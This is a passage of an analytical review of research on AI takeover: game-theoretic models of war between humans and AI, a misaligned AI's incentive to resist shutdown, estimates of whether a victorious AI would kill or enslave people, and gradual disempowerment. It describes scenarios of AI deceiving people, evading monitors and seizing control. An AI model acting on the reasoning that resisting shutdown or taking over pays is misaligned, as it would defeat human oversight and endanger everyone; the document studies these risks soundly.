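Goldstein's third cause of war is about how far the fighting would go once it started. In a limited war, each side tries to improve its position for a later settlement, while in a total war each tries to incapacitate the other completely. Goldstein illustrates the choice with the table below, in which the first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

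| | Other side wages total war | Other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Wage total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limit the war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so with these numbers a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on such limits through focal points, conspicuous lines that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These lines work best when they apply to both sides, so that a country that spares enemy cities can hope the enemy will spare its own.

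Goldstein thinks this symmetry would be missing in a war with AI. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for the safety of their own. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Data centres may stand inside human cities, where humans could not destroy them without killing many people. Without a recognisable limit at which to stop, the conflict could escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to contain it.

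This part of the bargaining literature bears most directly on how many people would die. The argument is plausible, but it probably overstates how little the two sides would have in common. Both would need electricity, for example, so both might benefit from an agreement to spare power stations. A total war could also end well short of extinction, because an AI could incapacitate its human enemies by disarming them.

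### Remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause. Better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work and war games would reduce disagreement about who would win. Limits on the growth of capabilities, and especially on AI systems improving other AI systems, would slow the shift in power. To create focal points, people could separate civilian AI from military AI, or publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a computing cluster. They could also give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war would be about its borders. Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AI systems to act together, such as by building them with very different architectures. He further proposes letting them take part in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other.

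Some of these proposals conflict. Granting AI systems their own territory would give them something to lose, but also a base from which to organise and grow. It would be one of the power-shifting bargains that Goldstein warns about.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops another of Goldstein's proposals, increasing trade between humans and AI, into a legal argument. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner has good reason to switch off even a partly misaligned system, because a replacement that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and since governments would take the owner's side, it has a reason to disable them as well. The owner gets most of the benefit of the shutdown, while most of the risk falls on everyone else. The result is a prisoner's dilemma,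 in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

The obvious legal solutions don't work well in this model. Threats of punishment do little to deter the AI, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would help the AI about as much as it hurt humans, and humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. A contract not to destroy each other couldn't be enforced, because the victim of a breach wouldn't survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose smaller rights: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing time. Over many such exchanges, both sides could come to gain more from peace than from victory.

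Fearon's gunslinger example shows that this proposal works only if trade makes each side worth more to the other alive than dead. Repeated dealings normally encourage cooperation because each side can punish a betrayal later, but a side that has been eliminated can't punish anyone. If a successful surprise attack is worth 80 to the AI and peace without trade is worth 40, trade will keep the peace only if the AI expects to gain more than 40 from trading.

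### The confrontation game

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the conflict without bargaining. The AI can either live with the risk that humans will shut it down or accept a one-off loss to remove that risk by taking over.

In the main example, the AI earns one unit of reward per period and values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. Humans shut it down with a probability of 1% per period. If it stays under human control, its expected reward is

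1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

An AI that earns a reward of 1 each period, discounts each period by 1% and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period can expect rewards worth about 50.25 if it doesn't fight. If it takes over, it gives up the current period's reward and then collects rewards forever, which are worth 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, minus its losses in the fight. It therefore gains by fighting if those losses are below 48.75. A less patient AI, which discounts each period by 10% and faces a 10% risk of shutdown, gains only if its losses are below about 3.74. One that discounts by half and faces a 50% risk wouldn't fight even if fighting caused it no losses.

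Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, humans who know this won't trust it, and there is no peaceful equilibrium (an arrangement that both sides have reason to keep to). If fighting would leave the AI worse off, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because humans who wrongly suspect the AI may still strike first.

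Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to fight. This is stronger than the model justifies, since the incentive disappears if the AI is impatient enough or would lose enough by fighting. A takeover also always succeeds in the model. If it succeeded half the time, and failure meant shutdown, attacking would be worth at most 49.5 in the main example, slightly less than staying under control. Even if success were certain, cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period would mean that the AI gained from attacking only if its losses were below about 8, rather than 48.75. A believable promise of restraint would therefore do much to prevent an attack, although Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could make one.

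### Peace on bad terms

The models so far compare peace with war. Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, and finds that humans could lose a great deal without any fighting. The main model has four parameters that matter most here:

- Independence is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without humans. At 0 it depends on them completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- Alignment is the weight the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal, from 0 to 1.
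- The human cost of conflict is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans would lose if bargaining failed.
- The AI's cost of conflict is the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.

If bargaining fails, an AI might outbid people for land and energy instead of going to war. This would also leave people with less than they had before.

Suppose the AI gives human welfare no weight and conflict costs it nothing. It will share resources with humans only to keep their cooperation. If it could produce half of its output alone, cooperation is worth the other half, and it will give up at most half of the resources. Humans, for their part, need enough to be as well off as before AI. Both sides can gain only if

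independence < 1 − the share humans need

In Mohseni's numerical case, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, which gives them a welfare of about 0.63. If AI raises s to 3, they reach the same level with a third of the resources. Both sides can then gain as long as the AI's independence is below two thirds. An AI that could produce 80% of its output alone would offer at most 20% of the resources, which isn't enough. (Humans also need some minimum share to keep their labour and institutions going, but it is only 5% in this case and doesn't affect the limit.)

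The condition doesn't include the AI's capability. An AI that became a thousand times more productive but needed people as much as before could still make a deal that benefited both sides. Mohseni assumes that AI's independence from people will rise with its capability, as AI learns to do all human work and robots take over the supply of chips and power. That assumption could fail if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

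Even when a mutually beneficial deal exists, humans may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if negotiations broke down. Suppose a breakdown would halve their pre-AI welfare, to about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would have to offer them only slightly more than that, which takes about 13% of the resources. Humans would be right to accept, and there would be no fighting, but humans would be only about half as well off as before AI. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely.

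Once the AI is fully independent, humans could be protected by their ability to do damage or by the AI's alignment. In the numerical case, they could keep their old standard of living if a breakdown would reduce the AI's output by more than a third. For alignment to protect them when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the AI must give human welfare a weight of about 0.90 if its capability is 10, and about 0.999 if its capability is 1,000. These figures depend on the model's units of welfare, and they approach 1 only if the AI's appetite for resources has no limit. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, much weaker alignment could be enough. Mohseni argues that the appetite would be unlimited but does not prove it.

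The model also includes a version of the power-shift problem in which humans can halt AI development before the AI becomes independent. In one example, Mohseni varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When the AI has no alignment, humans halt development in 65% of cases even though continuing on agreed terms would have benefited both sides. At an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86% because the present arrangement is better for humans and they have more to lose. At 0.998, it falls to zero. A binding promise about later terms would also prevent these halts, but humans would have to secure it while they still had leverage.

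### Wars between AI systems

The same reasoning applies to two AI systems with different goals. Suppose they have equal chances of winning a war over 100 units, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. But if one system's next upgrade will raise its chance of victory to 0.9, its rival can expect at most 20 by waiting, so it does better to attack now for an expected 40.

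Two AI systems at war might find focal points for limiting the fighting more easily than an AI and humans would, because both systems would have data centres to protect. But the limits they agreed on might not protect people. The bargaining range depends only on the losses that the combatants care about. If both systems were indifferent to humans, and a war killed a billion people and inflicted a loss of 10 on each system, the total loss in the model would still be 20.

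Saklakov discusses, without proving, several ways that having more AI systems could make peace harder. One system might attack humans first to gain an advantage over a rival, and a single system with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into a conflict. Two systems aligned with humans might still fight each other over small differences in their goals. Mohseni finds that competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above what human cooperation is worth to the AI systems. Copies of the same model might not compete at all.

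Competition could also favour the least generous systems. If aligned systems leave a third of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned ones grow faster unless penalties take at least a third of their resources on average. Monitors that caught half of the misaligned systems and confiscated half of what each caught system had would take only a quarter on average, which is too little to remove the advantage.

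### AI that is too strong to bargain with

An AI far more powerful than humanity might have no reason to negotiate. Goldstein accepts this and limits the analysis to AI of roughly human power, noting that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein also exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, since these may need nothing from humans and be able to attack them without risk.

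Fearon's arithmetic still works in this case, but humans would get almost nothing from a deal. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, and humans would win a war with probability 0.01 and could reduce the AI's payoff from fighting by only 0.5. The AI would value war at 98.5, so it would leave humans at most 1.5. Because the AI would gain so little from negotiating, even a slight inconvenience could make it prefer to attack.

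The importance of this objection depends on how long AI remains roughly as powerful as humans. Salib and Goldstein expect this middle range to be wide and to last through the short and medium term. They add that humans might stay useful even to an AI that was better at everything, because it could save its own limited time for the most valuable work. Mohseni replies that human work must also be worth more to the AI than the resources humans need. Goldstein's own argument contains a tension, because the rapid self-improvement that makes a preventive war likely would also move AI quickly through the range in which the bargaining model applies.

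### What the models leave out

A prediction that war will start is little help in predicting whether the winner will exterminate the loser. Baliga and Sjöström describe the standard assumption that war is a lottery that ends the game and gives the winner everything. The loser gets a payoff of zero, which could represent death, forced labour or poverty. The models of AI conflict are no more specific. Salib and Goldstein treat disempowering the other side and destroying it as a single move. In Saklakov's model, a takeover could mean killing people or disabling an off-switch. In Mohseni's model, humans who lose all their welfare may be dead or enslaved.

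How the winner would treat the defeated can still affect whether a war starts. In the power-shift example, humans attacked because fighting now was worth 50 to them and waiting was worth at most 30. If they expected a victorious AI to exterminate them, and counted this as a further loss of 100, fighting now would be worth only 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 10, so they might prefer to wait and accept a poor bargain. The models can include such a figure, but it has to come from a separate argument about what a victorious AI would do with people.

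## Arguments about whether a victorious AI would kill, keep or enslave people

If AI systems seized effectively all power, the fate of the survivors would depend on the systems' goals and on whether they still needed human work. Nobody has observed such systems, so writers argue from general claims about goals, resources and growth. Most of the probabilities they give assume a successful takeover. If a takeover has a 10% chance, a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk of extinction.

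### Resources and rivals

An AI could have reason to kill everyone even if it did not hate people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can achieve more of its goals with more resources. Such an AI could use the energy in human bodies and in the plants and animals that people live on. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area.

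The Sun holds far more energy than living things do, but Soares argues that an AI could harvest the biosphere as well as build in space. Harvesting it would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more energy than it used. Soares also told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect". For example, if the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

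Soares also argues that people would be dangerous to leave alive because, having just built one superintelligence, they might build another that could be a real rival. Killing them would be easier than monitoring everyone closely enough to catch every attempt. A reader of the essay objected that guarding people would take few resources, since an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human for little more than it takes to keep that human alive. That seems right for an AI whose industry already covers the planet, but one that had only just won might have no police to spare. The danger from rivals is therefore a stronger reason to kill people early on, while the demand for resources becomes more important later.

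### The price of sparing people

Leaving Earth its sunlight would cost very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out the price for an AI that has enclosed the Sun. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is

π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

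or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, compares this to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but being able to afford it is no reason to do it. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would be slightly worse off for leaving a gap in its collectors and would have no reason to leave one.

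The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from similar figures but is much less sure that people would die. In a reply to Soares, Christiano estimated that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because the fastest possible industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet habitable would take the AI about a month longer. A trillionth of humanity's income is roughly $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on honouring gods that most others don't believe in. An AI with similarly varied preferences might spend as much on people.

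Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A month is a very small part of the billions of years in which the AI could use those resources. Keeping people alive only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth of them.

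The two sides therefore largely agree that an AI would give up few resources by keeping people alive, but disagree about whether it would want to do so at all. Christiano calls this the crux, since even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the small gain in resources from killing them. A slight preference for a world without people could likewise be enough for the AI to kill them.

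Greenblatt describes two ways an AI might come to want people alive. Its training might make it care about them a little for their own sake, or it might gain something from others by keeping them alive. For example, it might one day meet aliens who would offer it something in return for preserving humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. In a related example from Christiano, people elsewhere in the universe who kept control of their AI simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat humans kindly. A victorious AI could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation. Soares finds the theory behind some of these ideas confused, and they rest on a long chain of assumptions about aliens and how an AI would reason.

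Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them. Suppose two AI systems are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It will then have a third of the total instead of half, which is a lot to give up for a mild preference. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Impatience could also discourage an AI from pausing. An AI that cared only about the next ten years would lose nearly 1% of that time to a month's delay, though, as in Saklakov's model, it would also have less reason to take over. Finally, an AI might never get round to protecting people, as people and organisations seldom do much about their lowest priorities.

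### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from slight concern in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that an AI might pick up some humanlike preferences. They deny that these would lead to a small but pleasant future for humans, because almost none of the ways of caring slightly about people would give people what they want.

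Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how many possibilities there are with an AI that wants free people to get what they wish for. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might copy human brains into a simulated world and leave them there, where the first person to master the controls could rule forever. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the actual outcome to be stranger than these examples.

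They also argue that preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change it. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he considered replacing humanity with an optimised imitation to be a form of killing it.

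Part of the disagreement is over which outcomes count as survival. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if the AI changes them drastically without their consent, but thinks such changes unlikely. The rest is over how minds acquire preferences. Christiano expects the process to be messy, which could easily leave the AI with some small regard for the civilisation that built it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. The behaviour of present AI systems can't settle this. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time in training may do so for many different reasons, and few of those would protect people from it once it could reshape the world.

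### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combines these considerations into an estimate that uses some unusual definitions. Extinction counts only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. People who agree to live on as digital copies count as alive, though by the ordinary definition humanity would be extinct if only copies remained.

The first part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive fails to protect them, because of competition, impatience or neglect. The chance that a motive exists and is sufficient is then

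0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance that the motive makes up more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the result to about 72%. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly more. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, but does not derive this figure from the others.

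The AI might also want to kill people, or to transform them in ways that amount to killing them. It might have acquired strong preferences about humans because humans featured heavily in its training. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

The takeover itself could also be deadly. Killing people might make victory more certain, especially for a weaker AI, and failed attempts by other systems might kill many more. But an AI might want human allies for a while. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

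| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| Motives to kill or transform people | 4% | Not estimated |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If the causes were independent, the total would be slightly lower, at 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore

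0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but it is consistent with the other figures. Those for industrial expansion and the takeover alone imply about 34% if the two are independent.

The result depends heavily on the first input. One reader agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, made up of about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for acausal trade with surviving humans, and 5 to 10% for dealings with aliens. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with no motive to spare people would end up killing all of them, so replacing the 85% estimate with 15% raises the chance of extinction from about 25% to at least 85%. Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and the people who expect everyone to die comes from this one judgement about the psychology of a machine that doesn't yet exist.

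These figures are judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against, though the calculation makes it easy to see which guess matters most. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and has given different answers elsewhere. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a victorious AI kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance in those cases that it kills everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. A later edit lowered the 50% to 20%, which would put extinction below the 25% in the notes.

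### Few deaths or almost everyone

An average death toll of 50% could mean that about half of humanity dies in most takeovers, or that half of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody. Greenblatt's estimate includes many outcomes between zero deaths and extinction. John Clark Levin argues in response that such intermediate outcomes are unlikely, and that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them.

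Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if, for example, an AI's factories began to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to spare some of them even if that made winning harder, but not enough to avoid killing billions. Levin adds that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

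Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. This comparison is weaker than the argument about resistance, because an AI could stop killing once it had won, while the forces in a crash do not change once half the passengers are dead. For example, the AI might release a disease that broke organised resistance and then find the survivors too weak to be worth hunting down. Levin would reply that few such situations are stable, since the survivors could become a threat again, but that depends on how easily the AI could guard them.

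Levin gives a 29% chance of human extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates include futures with no AI takeover. If AI does take over, Levin puts the expected share of people killed at about 89%, much higher than Greenblatt's 50%.

The 89% follows if a takeover happens in exactly the 37% of futures in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle group loses half of humanity on average:

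(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

On this reading, a nearly bloodless takeover is impossible. If 10 of the 63 percentage points assigned to few deaths were for takeovers in which the AI disarmed people but left them alive, the expected share of deaths would fall to about 70%. The 29% also covers outcomes in which a zoo-like remnant of people survives, so it does not give the chance of literal extinction.

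### When forced labour would pay

An AI that wanted only resources would have reason to enslave people while it needed their work and force was the cheapest way to get it. Suppose each day of a miner's labour costs the AI 3 units in food and shelter and 2 in guards. The AI would stop using forced labour once a machine could do the same work for less than 5 units. If people would do the job willingly for food, shelter and 1 unit of pay, the AI would have no reason to use force in the first place.

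Whether a victorious AI would keep people alive therefore depends partly on how long it needed human workers. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which AI systems and their machines could keep running and multiplying if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and build the robots that did this work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that an AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy itself too. Until then, it might manipulate or coerce some people into building what it lacked. Enslavement is most plausible if AI systems firmly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks, which Cotra thinks might happen.

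In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI would need people. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He expects robots that match humans in dexterity, durability and cost to take a long time to develop, and then another ten or twenty years to manufacture in large enough numbers. He adds that much practical knowledge, such as the settings of a particular machine in a chip factory, isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these tasks, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. It might even do without robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines based on biology.

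Well before robots could do everything, an AI could rely on unskilled workers. Cotra and Lee imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this might be technically possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread over the world. Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough, and guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions.

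An AI's dependence on human workers would not necessarily protect everyone else. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of humanity. They would need farmers, doctors and others to support them, but the total might still be far below 8 billion. The fewer workers an AI needed, the more easily it could find them. Cotra points out that once it needed only hundreds or thousands, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much more feasible.

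An AI might not need force even while it depended on people. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) observes in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* that people already voluntarily build data centres, power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, and connect AI to their weapons. He imagines an AI that wants servants and decides to let people believe it is serving them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would begin with open slavery. But the people in Stock's examples work for wages and believe that humans are in charge, so the argument applies best to a takeover nobody has noticed. After an open war, many would presumably refuse to work. And people who serve an AI because it has deceived them are not enslaved in the usual sense, since nobody is coercing them.

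The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that domestication is more likely than extinction because an AI would need people to pay for its servers, replace broken fans and repair cables. Trying to exterminate people would also provoke sabotage and generations of guerrilla war. An intelligent AI would therefore reward human partners and champions, much as humans turned wolves into companions. This is a good reason for an AI not to kill everyone while it depends on them. But the essay doesn't show that the dependence would last, and it expects robots to take over work in kitchens and warehouses.

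Stock doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but describes how it might. An AI could wait a hundred years while people automated everything and forgot how to live without machines, and then switch itself off. Stock supposes that 95% of people would die within months, after which the AI could restart and hunt down the rest. Physical studies would be needed to establish whether so many would die, but the scenario shows that an AI's need for human labour may only postpone extinction.

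Salib and Goldstein's argument that people could stay useful to a more capable AI uses comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each of two countries wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. Yudkowsky's objection, which is close to Mohseni's, is that the calculation assumes both countries go on existing and doesn't show that the less productive country's work is worth more than its land.

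Horses are the usual precedent for workers replaced by machines. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910, although some remained useful for farming and sport. Horses survive today mostly because people like them. An AI that had ruled over human workers would also have to consider that they might rebel, a risk tractor companies didn't face from horses. Cotra describes a later stage of automation at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal, because their help would only get in the way.

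These arguments support Turchin and Denkenberger's view that enslavement by an AI would be a passing stage. It might last years on Cotra's forecast and decades on Lee's. It could last much longer if AI never becomes self-sufficient, an outcome to which Lee gives a 10 to 20% chance. Enslavement could also continue after it stopped being economically useful if the rulers valued having servants, as a human dictator with an AI army might well do. An AI would need a preference for human service in particular, which is a narrower requirement than wanting people alive.

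### Captivity without work, and treatment worse than death

Once machines had replaced them, the former workers would be in the position of the people in Soares's original argument. If the AI cared slightly about them, it might keep them alive with no work to do. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive wouldn't preserve Earth, since it would take fewer resources to house them in a shelter while industry destroyed the biosphere. People in a comfortable shelter would not be slaves, because nobody would want their labour, but they would have lost control of their future and perhaps the freedom to leave.

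Christiano separates dying from having a bad future. In a set of rough guesses, he gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover and an 11% chance to most humans dying because of one, which implies that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. He gave a much higher chance, 46%, to humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, because that figure included other causes such as war and permanent dystopia. He warned against treating any of these guesses as precise. Greenblatt thinks that most people concerned about AI should act much the same now whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely after a takeover. One of Soares's readers disagreed, arguing that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will die.

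Treatment worse than death would require a different motive from slavery or idle captivity. An AI that wanted only labour would have no reason to make people suffer more than was needed to keep them working, and an indifferent one would have no reason to make them suffer at all. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely, but not negligibly so, that an AI would have acquired strong and strange preferences about humans in training, or would hurt people to threaten some other agent that cared about them. An AI that cared slightly about people could also end up treating them this badly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one possibility, a small habitable world in which the AI satisfies every human desire, including the desire for revenge.

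## Arguments that humans could lose control without a war

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever attacked them. The argument that AI will take over by 2100 depends on five claims: people become able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity, somebody builds it, at least one such system is misaligned, that system tries to take power, and it succeeds. If "could" in the first claim means that the system would succeed if it tried, the fifth claim is nearly true by definition. Someone who gives each of the other four an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of a takeover. A nuclear war that halted technological progress might make the first claim false.

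The main alternative to this account does not depend on the third and fourth claims. In it, people hand over one task after another because AI does each one better or more cheaply, and each system may do exactly what its owner wants.

### Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they work badly if they treat too many people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work, the dependence disappears, and people's deliberate influence weakens too, since employers lose nothing when people they don't need go on strike.

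The economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of income had stayed near 60% for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. But firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals using AI, and students would stop learning skills they expected AI to acquire. People might get no warning from wages, which rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete in a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues.

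Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people start with all of the world's income, and their income then doubles while the economy grows fiftyfold. They are relatively disempowered because they now command only 4% of the total, so most of the economy no longer responds to what they want. If competition for land and energy then raises the price of food tenfold, their doubled income buys only a fifth as much food as at the start. They are then absolutely disempowered because they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world. In Mohseni's bargaining model, too, people can lose most of their welfare without any fighting.

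Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If they antagonise the army or the police too much, those forces might refuse orders or let somebody else seize power. AI could replace soldiers and police, and surveillance could stop a protest before it began. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Duvenaud expects mass unemployment to give governments a new reason to restrict protest, because they could hardly tolerate 30 or 40% of people being free to block roads all day. People who shared a fixed budget of state support would also have less reason to defend each other's freedom of speech, because any group that argued well for itself would take money from the rest.

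The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful ideology could keep spreading after the people it harmed were gone. The evidence so far is slight. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with it went viral and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like it. AI helped keep the personality in circulation, but people spread it first.

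Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a state tries to correct a bad economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, it only shifts the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that had less need of their taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI early, before governments lose the incentive to look after people. That might secure the payments, but it would also give governments the income that makes them less dependent on their citizens.

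The loss of control would be irreversible once no vote, purchase, strike or revolt could change the outcome. People might still live comfortably for a long time. Duvenaud imagines them in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling, until land or energy runs short. The government might then consider it decadent to let a family keep an acre that could power millions of simulated minds. People could die out because they could no longer afford to live, and Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is a mixture in which people gradually lose some of their influence and then either fail to align a powerful AI or face a much faster takeover.

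### An accumulation of smaller shocks

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single superintelligence spreads through every important system, and each gain in resources makes the next one easier. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause limited damage in different places, and the damage interacts. Suppose a society suffers a serious shock every two months and needs one month to repair the damage. It can cope indefinitely, but if distrust and unemployment lengthen each repair to three months, unrepaired damage builds up even though the shocks are no worse.

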